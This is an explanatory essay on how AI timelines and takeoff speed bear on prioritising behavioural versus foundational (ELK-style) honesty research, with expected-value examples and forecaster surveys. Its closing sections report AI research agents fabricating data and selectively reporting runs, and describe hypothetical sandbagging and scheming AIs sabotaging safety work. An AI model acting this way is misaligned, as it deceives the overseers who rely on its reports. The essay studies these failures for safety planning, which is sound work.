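# How AI Timelines and Takeoff Speed Change the Value of Near-Term Honesty Research

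## What are timelines, takeoff and honesty research?

AI honesty research is the study of how to get AI systems to say what they believe, and how to tell whether they do. Some researchers prompt, train and question the language models that companies already sell, and measure how often they answer honestly. Others work on problems closer to philosophy and mathematics, such as what it means for a neural network to believe something, and how a person could find out what it believes when nobody can check the answer. The field has too few researchers to do everything at once, so people who worry about advanced AI disagree about which work should come first. Much of that disagreement depends on forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive and how fast it will improve afterwards.

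### Timelines

A person's timelines are their estimate of how long AI will take to reach some stated level of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defines the word similarly in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and notes that people who use it often have different milestones in mind. One common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as a person across the board, though there is no agreed test for it. A narrower one is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems do all the work of building better AI systems. A more distant one is superintelligence, which a petition against building it, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, defines as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A forecast of "2028" is therefore hard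 to interpret without knowing which milestone the forecaster means.

The milestones are also easier to separate than casual talk suggests. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the outlook common among people who work on AI risk into three claims: AI will soon automate most of AI research, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt that the world will change much within the decade.

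By November 2026 some people's timelines had become very short. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop of AI improving AI, now seemed due in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) traced much of the alarm to a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Mother Jones reported that even most people who fear AI takeover expected the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. Mowshowitz put the chance that superintelligence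 able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at under one half, though not far under.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "long timelines" for a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045. In this debate, "short" can mean next year, and "long" can mean about two decades away.

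### Takeoff

Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years.

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect human-level AI in 2028. Anna thinks that AI systems will then take over AI research, that each generation will build a better one, and that superintelligence will follow within months. Ben thinks that chips, factories and slow experiments will keep limiting the pace of research, and that superintelligence is still decades away. They have the same timelines to human-level AI but quite different views of takeoff. Their timelines to superintelligence also differ, which is another reason to specify the level of AI when discussing timelines.

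Real disagreements look much like this one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take very long to transform the physical world. She asks readers to imagine that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own progress this much until machines can also do the physical work of making chips and data centres, so the transformation takes years. She suspects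 that most sceptics expect no takeoff, only somewhat faster research, or research that keeps its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. Ben is closest to these sceptics.

Estimates of how long takeoff will last depend on where people start and stop measuring. Forecasters who set a low bar for "AGI" start measuring early, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they really do. Cotra thinks this is common among people with the very shortest timelines. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson uses an economic model of takeoff, which he measures from the point where AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point where it can do all of them. If training AGI took far less computation than his central estimate, he would give about a 40% chance that this period lasts under a year and about a 70% chance that it lasts under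 three. He estimates the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess is that it would take less than a year unless people choose to slow down.

Timelines and takeoff are separate ideas, but forecasts of them are correlated. In Davidson's model, lower training requirements for AGI speed up takeoff, and they would presumably bring AGI sooner as well. Cotra notes that people who expect a slow takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science, and Forethought expects a slower takeoff in its 2045 scenario than in its earlier ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, instead links short timelines to slow takeoff, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems today and they could agree to move slowly more easily than a crowded field could later. That argument depends on the companies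 coordinating, but it is enough to make a slow takeoff that starts soon worth planning for.

### Truthful and honest

In everyday speech, "honest" and "truthful" mean nearly the same thing, but researchers distinguish them because an AI system can be one without being the other. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in avoiding falsehoods. An honest system with a false belief can therefore say something false.

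A model can be honest and still say something false. For example, a user might ask a model what happens if you break a mirror, and it might answer, "Seven years of bad luck." When the user asks whether it really thinks so, it says yes. The model is being honest if it does believe this, as a person might who picked up the superstition as a child and never questioned it.

Suppose a model believes that the Earth is flat but tells a quizmaster that it is round, because that answer scores better on science quizzes. When the quizmaster asks whether this is its own view, the model says yes. Evans gives this case in *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals. It reverses the mirror conversation, because the model's statement about the Earth is true but the model does not believe it.

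Both stories stipulate what the model believes, which nobody can do with a real model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did repeat the mirror myth. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), imagines then asking such a model whether the superstition is true and being told that it is only a superstition. If a person answered this way, we would say they knew all along. But a language model learns to predict how text continues, and both replies are likely continuations of the text before them, so it is not clear that "sincere" or "lying" fits. Evans asks a sharper question. If a model can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no", does the model know that the answer is yes?

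Evans and colleagues made truthfulness their target largely to avoid this question, since one can check a statement against the world without any theory of machine belief. They were also concerned about incentives. If developers face strong pressure to sell systems that make convenient false claims, and the only test is honesty, they may end up with systems that sincerely believe the falsehoods. A truthfulness test would catch those systems. They also hold that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This is compatible with the flat-Earth quiz player, because a model can get one topic right against its own beliefs but could hardly avoid false statements on every topic without mostly accurate beliefs.

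A truthfulness standard requires somebody to judge what is true. The one Evans and his colleagues proposed forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. People can apply that standard to claims about mirrors and medicines, but Evans points out that future models may know things humans cannot easily reproduce. If nobody can check an answer, we can only hope that the system reports what it thinks, so honesty again becomes the property that matters.

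### Two families of honesty research

Researchers using behavioural honesty methods try to make a model's statements match what it believes by prompting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) or questioning it, and they judge the result by what the model says. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, for example, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques such as prompting to try to make a text-based assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless". They found that modest interventions helped more as models got larger and did not reduce the performance of large models. This was an encouraging sign that simple methods might keep working as models grew, but it covers only behaviour that the researchers knew how to score.

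Foundational work on belief and elicitation asks what a model's beliefs are and how to extract them when humans cannot verify the answer, which are questions that scoring leaves open. The standard example is eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. If a plan would work by tampering with the camera, the AI in some sense knows this, since otherwise it could not predict the picture, but the people watching see a safe diamond. The problem is how to train the AI to tell them. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting models to honestly answer "straightforward" questions, whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model. EleutherAI, a research group that works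 on open models, writes in its own *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the usual approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks, but that there is no surefire way to find out what it believes.

Some tools are useful to both families of research. Interpretability studies what happens inside a network, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether the network represents a sentence as true. A company could use a probe on today's models as a rough lie detector, to check whether its honesty training worked. A theorist could use the same probe to ask whether anything inside the network counts as a belief. Evans listed interpretability among the areas he hoped to fund, and was most optimistic about projects aimed at the truthfulness or honesty of existing models.

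Some experiments also use ordinary fine-tuning to study a theoretical question. Evans recommends one, based on an idea of Paul Christiano's, starting with a model that translates German, Spanish and French into English. Researchers would train it to answer questions honestly about the German and Spanish, then check whether it answers honestly about the French. This would test whether honesty carries over to subjects on which the model wasn't trained to be honest.

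### Where the work began

Three publications within about three months gave the field most of its vocabulary. *Truthful AI*, published in October 2021, covers laws and institutions as much as training, and argues for setting standards before AI speech becomes a large part of public life. On 14 December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Christiano founded, announced its ELK report. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It wanted a worst-case solution, meaning a method that works however training shapes the model's insides. ARC hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

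In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, published on 17 January 2022, Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, proposed building truthful language models as practice for the harder job of making AGI do what people want. His provisional target was an assistant that avoids negligent falsehoods in 99.9% of its unhedged claims in ordinary use, and that 90% of AI researchers could not trick into making one within ten exchanges. He thought this would take a lot of work but no fundamental insight, whereas ARC was looking for such an insight.

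ARC has continued to do theoretical research. Introducing Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the interviewer Rob Wiblin describes this work as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Christiano now expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two.

### The claim at issue

According to one argument, short timelines favour behavioural methods, while long timelines or a slow takeoff favour foundational work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems in their own safety work as the systems improve. If that happens within a few years, people will need to trust the reports of roughly human-level systems, AIs about as good as a strong human researcher, and will have to rely on the methods available then. Foundational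 work takes longer to produce useful results, so it benefits from every extra year before such systems arrive and, perhaps, from every extra year between their arrival and superintelligence.

Hilton listed a slow takeoff among the conditions under which he expected truthful language models, a behavioural programme, to be an especially good bet. This complicates the part of the claim about takeoff.

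## How do beliefs about timelines turn into a ranking of research projects?

Ranking two research projects takes more than a forecast. Anna, who expects human-level AI in 2028, still has to guess how much good each project could do by then. Someone who has no idea when human-level AI will come has to make the same guess for several dates and decide how much weight each date deserves.

The standard way to combine guesses like these is to calculate an expected value. Take a project meant to make an AI takeover less likely, where a takeover is an outcome in which AI systems seize control from people. Its value is

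$$\text{value} = \sum_s p_s \times r_s \times V_s$$

Here $s$ is a scenario, such as "AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027", and $p_s$ is its probability. The term $r_s$ is how much the project would cut the risk of takeover in that scenario, and $V_s$ is how good we should expect the future to be in that scenario if no takeover happens. The project's leverage in the scenario is the product $r_s V_s$.

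People who argue about timelines mostly focus on the first two terms. Some of them hold that short timelines deserve extra attention because the danger is greater and few people have prepared, so a single researcher could remove more risk. $V_s$ is easy to forget. Suppose a project prevents an AI takeover, but a dozen people then use obedient AI systems to seize power permanently. The project has done less good than it would have if the world had gone on to flourish. Forethought wrote a research note in January 2026 mainly to bring this term back into the argument.

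### Forethought's estimates

The note compares three scenarios, in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches that point first, governments have prepared little, and people who worry about AI takeover have more money than they can spend well in the time left. By 2035, China might be in the lead, and AI at today's level would have had most of a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, the authors think the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

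To estimate $V_s$, the two authors, Mia and Will, each guessed the chance that the world would avoid several other disasters, including a group of fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources, and a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. They also considered whether the people left in charge would have good enough values, and would think carefully and bargain fairly before fixing the future in place. Multiplying the chances, Mia got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. Will got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

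Will's figures are much lower than Mia's mainly because he doubts that the people in charge will have good enough values. He puts the chance that they will at 16% in the 2027 scenario, while Mia puts it at 57%. This disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of projects, because the ranking depends only on the ratios of $V_s$ between scenarios. Dividing every $V_s$ by five divides every project's score by five.

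Mia's ratio of 2035 to 2027 is 0.27/0.21, or about 1.29, and Will's is about 1.54. If the two scenarios are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it removes at least 29% more takeover risk than work aimed at 2035 on Mia's numbers, or 54% more on Will's. For example, if a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Work aimed at 2045 would have to remove 93% more risk than work aimed at 2035 on Mia's numbers, and 58% more on Will's.

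The middle scenario comes out best because short and long timelines carry different risks. On short timelines, the main worry is concentrated power. Mia puts the risk of a coup, in worlds where the United States dominates, at about 22% on short timelines, 10% on medium and 7% on long. On long timelines, the greater worry is authoritarian governments. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that nobody else can resist) on short timelines and a 50% chance on long ones.

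I would not lean on these numbers, and neither would Mia and Will.

Mia describes several of her entries as "illegible guesses". She and her coauthor expected long timelines to come out best and changed their minds only while filling in the table. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put the 2027 scenario on top. The table also seems to contain a small error, since Mia's four published probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. They care more about the conceptual point that people should count $V_s$ at all, which holds even if the numbers are wrong.

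Their advice depends on the reader's skills and resources. They think researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately can probably clear the 30% to 50% bar, and should therefore focus on short timelines. They point funders towards scenarios closer to 2035, because there are too few good projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars before 2027 and new staff take time to train. With more time, funders could build organisations and perhaps pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour. So a researcher who already fine-tunes models and a foundation that could endow a theory institute might agree on every probability and still sensibly back different kinds of honesty research.

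Some honesty work also does good in worlds where no takeover would have happened. Forethought lists better "societal epistemics", roughly a society's ability to work out what is true, among the things that could improve the future. The value of such work is the improvement in $V_s$ multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. That chance is higher on longer timelines, so Forethought tentatively recommends aiming this work at dates like 2045. The public truthfulness standards that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 belong at least partly in this category.

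### An invented example

Suppose a funder can back either a behavioural project on current models or a foundational project on extracting beliefs. The risk figures below are made up, and one unit could stand for 0.01 percentage points of takeover risk. The last column shows Mia's estimates.

| Scenario | Risk removed, behavioural | Risk removed, foundational | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
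| 2027 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The behavioural project is useful immediately but becomes less useful over time, because later systems may work differently or know things that nobody can score them on. The foundational project has produced almost nothing by 2027 but a great deal by 2045.

Carla gives the three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Her score for the behavioural project is

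$$(0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.21) + (0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.27) + (0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.14) \approx 0.159$$

and the same sum for the foundational project gives 0.117. David gives the scenarios 10%, 30% and 60%. He gets 0.086 for the behavioural project and 0.193 for the foundational one. Carla and David agree about what each project would achieve in each world, and about how good each world would be, and they still rank the projects in opposite orders.

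If we hold the 2035 scenario at 30% and move probability between the other two, the ranking flips when the 2027 scenario has about 39%. With Will's values it flips at about 45%, and if we treat all three futures as equally good, it flips at about 44%. So in this example, the term that Forethought worked hardest to estimate has little effect on the result.

Changing the guesses about how much risk each project removes moves the flip point more. For example, AI systems could perhaps do much of the foundational work by 2027 if people had prepared the questions. If that raised the foundational project's figure for 2027 from 0.1 to 0.6, the flip point would move from 39% to about 54%, and Carla would narrowly prefer the foundational project.

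The ranking also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the 2035 and 2045 scenarios. For someone who rules out 2045, a 22% chance of the 2027 scenario is enough to put the behavioural project ahead, because the two projects do about equally well in the 2035 scenario. If AI does much of the foundational work, the threshold rises to 39%. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of full automation by 2027 but rank the projects differently because one of them thinks it might still be 20 years off.

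### What forecasters expect

The recent forecast closest to Forethought's milestone is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. Its milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think this will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

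These forecasts changed a lot in a short time. In August, Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's 50% date was about 2030 and is now 2027. The main cause was METR's November report on Anthropic, which Lifland and his colleagues read as implying that AI now makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

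They then extended the trend in several ways. Most of the simple methods predicted the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027, and one, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, predicted it in mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they also required the runs to match the slower pace of May. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on what is happening inside one company. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up there were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

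These forecasters have had trouble choosing a measure before. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that their original model relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the longest coding tasks (in human working time) that AI can complete. They said this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on real internal research tasks and finds that the length of task its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts imply. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. So Naam and METR are mostly looking at different companies, and Anthropic could be speeding up while progress on OpenAI's real tasks lags behind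 the charts.

Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He added in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. In *Updates from METR report* (18 November 2026), Davidson took the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines but was less bullish than the AI Futures Project about what would follow.

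Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are forecasting different events. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who works on risks to humanity's survival, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. According to a chart in the same essay, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a 5-year period.

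Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they are for different milestones, and one person could consistently give a different year for each. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" as mid-2028. That milestone arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose good experiments, and AI that automates all white-collar work has to be good at law and accounting too. Ord's milestone requires a change in the world as well, so laboratories, factories and regulators can delay it. In a large survey that Ord cites, AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work such as plumbing.

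Conditional forecasts also need adjusting before they go into the formula. Lifland and his colleagues forecast what happens without a substantial deliberate slowdown, but the formula needs a probability that allows for one. Someone who puts full automation by the end of 2027 at 60% without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date, should use 45% (0.75 × 60%).

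A median alone is not enough either, because the formula needs the whole spread of the forecast. *Broad Timelines* reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which he made before the METR report. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

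With those warnings, we can roughly place people in the invented example. Lifland and his colleagues put more than half their probability on 2027, so they would back the behavioural project. Mowshowitz probably would too, because most of his remaining probability seems to fall soon after 2027, where the bar for the behavioural project is low. Ord puts less than 10% of his probability on dates up to the end of 2027 and more than half on dates after 2035. That puts him close to David, who prefers the foundational project, although Ord would presumably forecast a somewhat earlier date for the automation of AI research alone.

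Choosing the milestone is also difficult because the two projects have different deadlines. Behavioural methods have to be ready by the time companies start relying on AI systems to do alignment research. A way to extract beliefs that humans can't check has to be ready by the time AI systems know important things that humans can't check. If those dates are years apart, using one date for both projects will be misleading.

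### Work that can wait and work that can't

So far we have treated each project as something to do now or never. But a team that spends 2027 on behavioural methods can switch to theory in 2028 if the world still looks much the same, so it is better to ask what we lose by starting a project later.

David thinks full automation is probably a long way off. Suppose that starting the foundational project in 2028 would lose the whole 0.1 in the 2027 scenario, 0.2 of the 0.8 in 2035, and 0.1 of the 1.5 in 2045. Starting the behavioural project in 2028 would lose the whole 1.0 in the 2027 scenario and nothing in the later ones, because the team would have to adapt its methods to newer models anyway. With David's probabilities, the expected loss from delay is 0.027 for the foundational project and 0.021 for the behavioural one. These losses are close, even though the foundational project's score was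 more than twice the behavioural project's. With Carla's probabilities, the expected loss is about 0.030 for the foundational project and 0.105 for the behavioural one.

This reasoning is behind a common rule of thumb: do the short-timeline work now, and leave the long-timeline work for later if timelines turn out to be long. Forethought objects that something is lost if people put off all long-timeline work. The rule depends on little being lost by waiting, which I have simply assumed in David's case.

 

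Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, worked out when waiting does little harm and when it does a lot. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. A threat that is decades away is hard to see clearly, so people who work on it early may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that somebody else would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

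Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. The sooner researchers learn that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save. Training is useful for all the years that follow it. New recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's last consideration, serial depth, bears most directly on foundational research. Some work has to be done in order, and research on belief might be like this. Researchers have to work out what it means for a network to believe something, then design a method to extract its beliefs, then test that method on real models. Ten times as many researchers would not finish in a tenth of the time. He was less certain of this factor than of the others, and the examples he knew from business suggested that it matters over a couple of years at most.

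When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts had given 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he could advise people to spend a decade on recruiting and general preparation and leave specialist research until afterwards. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast doesn't have time to put off specialist research, so nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging distant problems, is hardly a reason for them to wait.

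For people with longer timelines, the difficulty of foreseeing future AI systems counts against both kinds of honesty research. A method that makes a 2026 chatbot more honest might not apply at all to whatever companies build in 2045. A worst-case solution would still apply, but the people looking for one may have misjudged which beliefs will matter. Early theory can still help guide later work. If researchers found good reasons to think that nobody can reliably extract some kinds of belief, companies would benefit from knowing early where not to rely on an AI system's word.

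Ord later added a reason to do specific research early, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when the danger will come, and the number of people working on it is growing. If it comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will have made more difference. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that supports a good deal of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and an extra researcher would make correspondingly less difference.

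### Should people plan for the whole range?

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that almost nobody should have short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow forecast to be reasonable. Many of them also have wide forecasts themselves, as Kokotajlo did. Ord wants governments and universities to prepare much more for AI arriving early. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on that possibility, and may be betting on it rather than hedging against it, though he says he doesn't know how the whole field divides its time.

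His example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Other slow options he lists include foundational research, doctorates and new research fields. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines.

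The argument is sound, but the 80% depends entirely on Ord's forecast. Someone who puts more than half their probability on a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and expects the world to change soon after, has to cut the value of the same five-year project by more than half. The project would then need to be more than twice as good as the quick alternative to be worth doing. Ord wrote eight months before the METR report, which persuaded several forecasters to move their dates forward by years. But a forecast that moves by years in three months might well move back, which supports his view that people should not plan around a single year.

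In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range but thought that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. At the time he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. That implies a chance well under 25% by the end of 2027, which would favour the foundational project under the made-up risk figures above. His forecast may have changed since. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

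But Greenblatt's case rests on more than probabilities. He thinks short timelines are riskier, so there is more risk to remove, and that it is easier to aim work at a world that resembles today's. He also thinks people reason better about things that are close and concrete. Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if they turn out to be short.

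In the example table, the behavioural project's transfer to longer timelines is the 0.6 units of risk it removes in 2035 and the 0.2 in 2045, and the foundational project's transfer to short timelines is the 0.1 it removes in 2027. If the behavioural project also removed 0.6 units in 2045, the probability of 2027 at which the ranking flips would fall from 39% to about 33%. If it removed 1.0, that probability would fall to about 25%. Better transfer helps the behavioural project, but the transfer would have to be very good for someone like David, who gives 2027 only 10%, to rank that project first.

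Forethought agrees with Greenblatt that people who work on short-timeline problems form a research community that can move on to other problems later. A team that has spent two years testing whether models report what they believe will have learned a lot about how models fail and will have working tests to adapt, though its methods may soon be outdated. By contrast, if timelines turn out to be short, an unfinished theory of machine belief would be of little use to a company that had to decide this year whether to trust an AI system's report.

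Some projects fall between the two families, which makes the choice less stark. The translation experiment that Evans recommended, for example, could produce a result within months, and that result would also bear on a foundational question. A project like this would score reasonably well in all three rows of the table.

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should go towards improving futures without a takeover, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. He didn't accept it, but said he was very uncertain. Mia and Will reached a conclusion close to this counterargument about the same kind of work.

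The formula also ranks only the next project. Even if behavioural work is the best choice for the first hundred researchers, it may not be for the next thousand, because earlier teams will have taken the best ideas. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Few researchers can avoid both problems on their own, but a field can by having some people on each kind of work.

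## Why would short timelines favour honesty methods for roughly human-level systems?

In the invented example, the behavioural project removed ten times as much risk as the foundational one if AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027. Those figures were made up, but people who favour behavioural methods have a reason to think the real ones look similar. They expect AI companies to hand much of the remaining alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) to AI systems. The argument has four premises:

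1. Human researchers will not finish alignment research before companies are able to build superintelligence.
2. Developers will rely on roughly human-level AI systems to do the rest.
3. Relying on these systems is safe only if they report the flaws, doubts and failures they know about.
4. Honesty methods developed on today's models will carry over to these systems, because the systems will resemble today's models.

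If all four are true, making today's models more honest is one of the most useful things a researcher can do before the handover, and with short timelines the handover is close.

### Why give the work to AI?

Christiano and colleagues described this hope in 2021 but did not share it. They wrote that people who are optimistic about alignment seem to believe either that ELK will be easy or that it will only be a problem for superintelligent AI. On the second view, companies can make do for now with weaker systems, whose work people can break into pieces they understand. Those systems could then help, for example "by solving alignment themselves". ARC wanted a worst-case solution so that nobody would have to depend on either hope.

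In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for delegating alignment research to AI. Learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and short timelines and a fast takeoff would leave little time for it. Carlsmith writes, "Humans, though, are slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb." His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still supervise it and check its work.

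Carlsmith thinks it makes sense to aim for a safe AI researcher first, even with plenty of time. A safe superintelligence could do alignment research, so building a safe AI researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. Anyone able to build the superintelligence could therefore build the researcher first and have its help. Companies would probably delegate alignment research to AI on long timelines too, but human researchers would have done more of the work by then and had longer to prepare.

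In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" safety measures, which developers could put in place quickly whenever needed, and they concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already train models. They accept that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they are unsure whether those would be ready in time. The methods they favour are "more ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner, but with rough edges", a description that fits behavioural honesty methods well but does not fit a theory of machine belief.

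Shah and colleagues also expect that AI may have to take on more safety work if automated research speeds up, because people would have little time to notice and react to new problems. AI has already begun some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that devise training methods to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The best of these methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The humans had only one attempt, so the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage. Still, companies seem unlikely to ignore help of this quality, and the premise that they will delegate looks the most likely of the four to hold.

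### An AI that reports on its own experiments

Suppose Emma works at an AI company and asks an AI system whether a new training method is safe. Over a weekend, the AI trains 40 small models with the method, tests them for cheating and deception, and writes a report concluding that the method is safe. Emma has one afternoon to decide whether the company should use the method on its next big model, which is enough time to read the report but not to repeat the experiments.

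The AI could leave out one of the 40 models because it lied to its testers, or invent the missing numbers after a run crashed. Real research agents have done similar things. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI research agents, cites analyses of logs in which agents' experiments failed to run. The agents made up placeholder data and reported their results as if nothing had gone wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Most of the improvement they had claimed disappeared once the improper selection was removed.

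The AI could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might know how to build a test that would expose a flaw in the method but run only easier ones. Emma would then read that all 40 models had passed, the same result she would see if the AI had searched hard and found nothing. Carlsmith worries that "scheming" AIs, roughly those that seek power against their developers' wishes and hide it, might sabotage safety research or hold back their best work. Sandbagging is harder to catch than a missing run, because an experiment the AI never tried leaves nothing in the logs.

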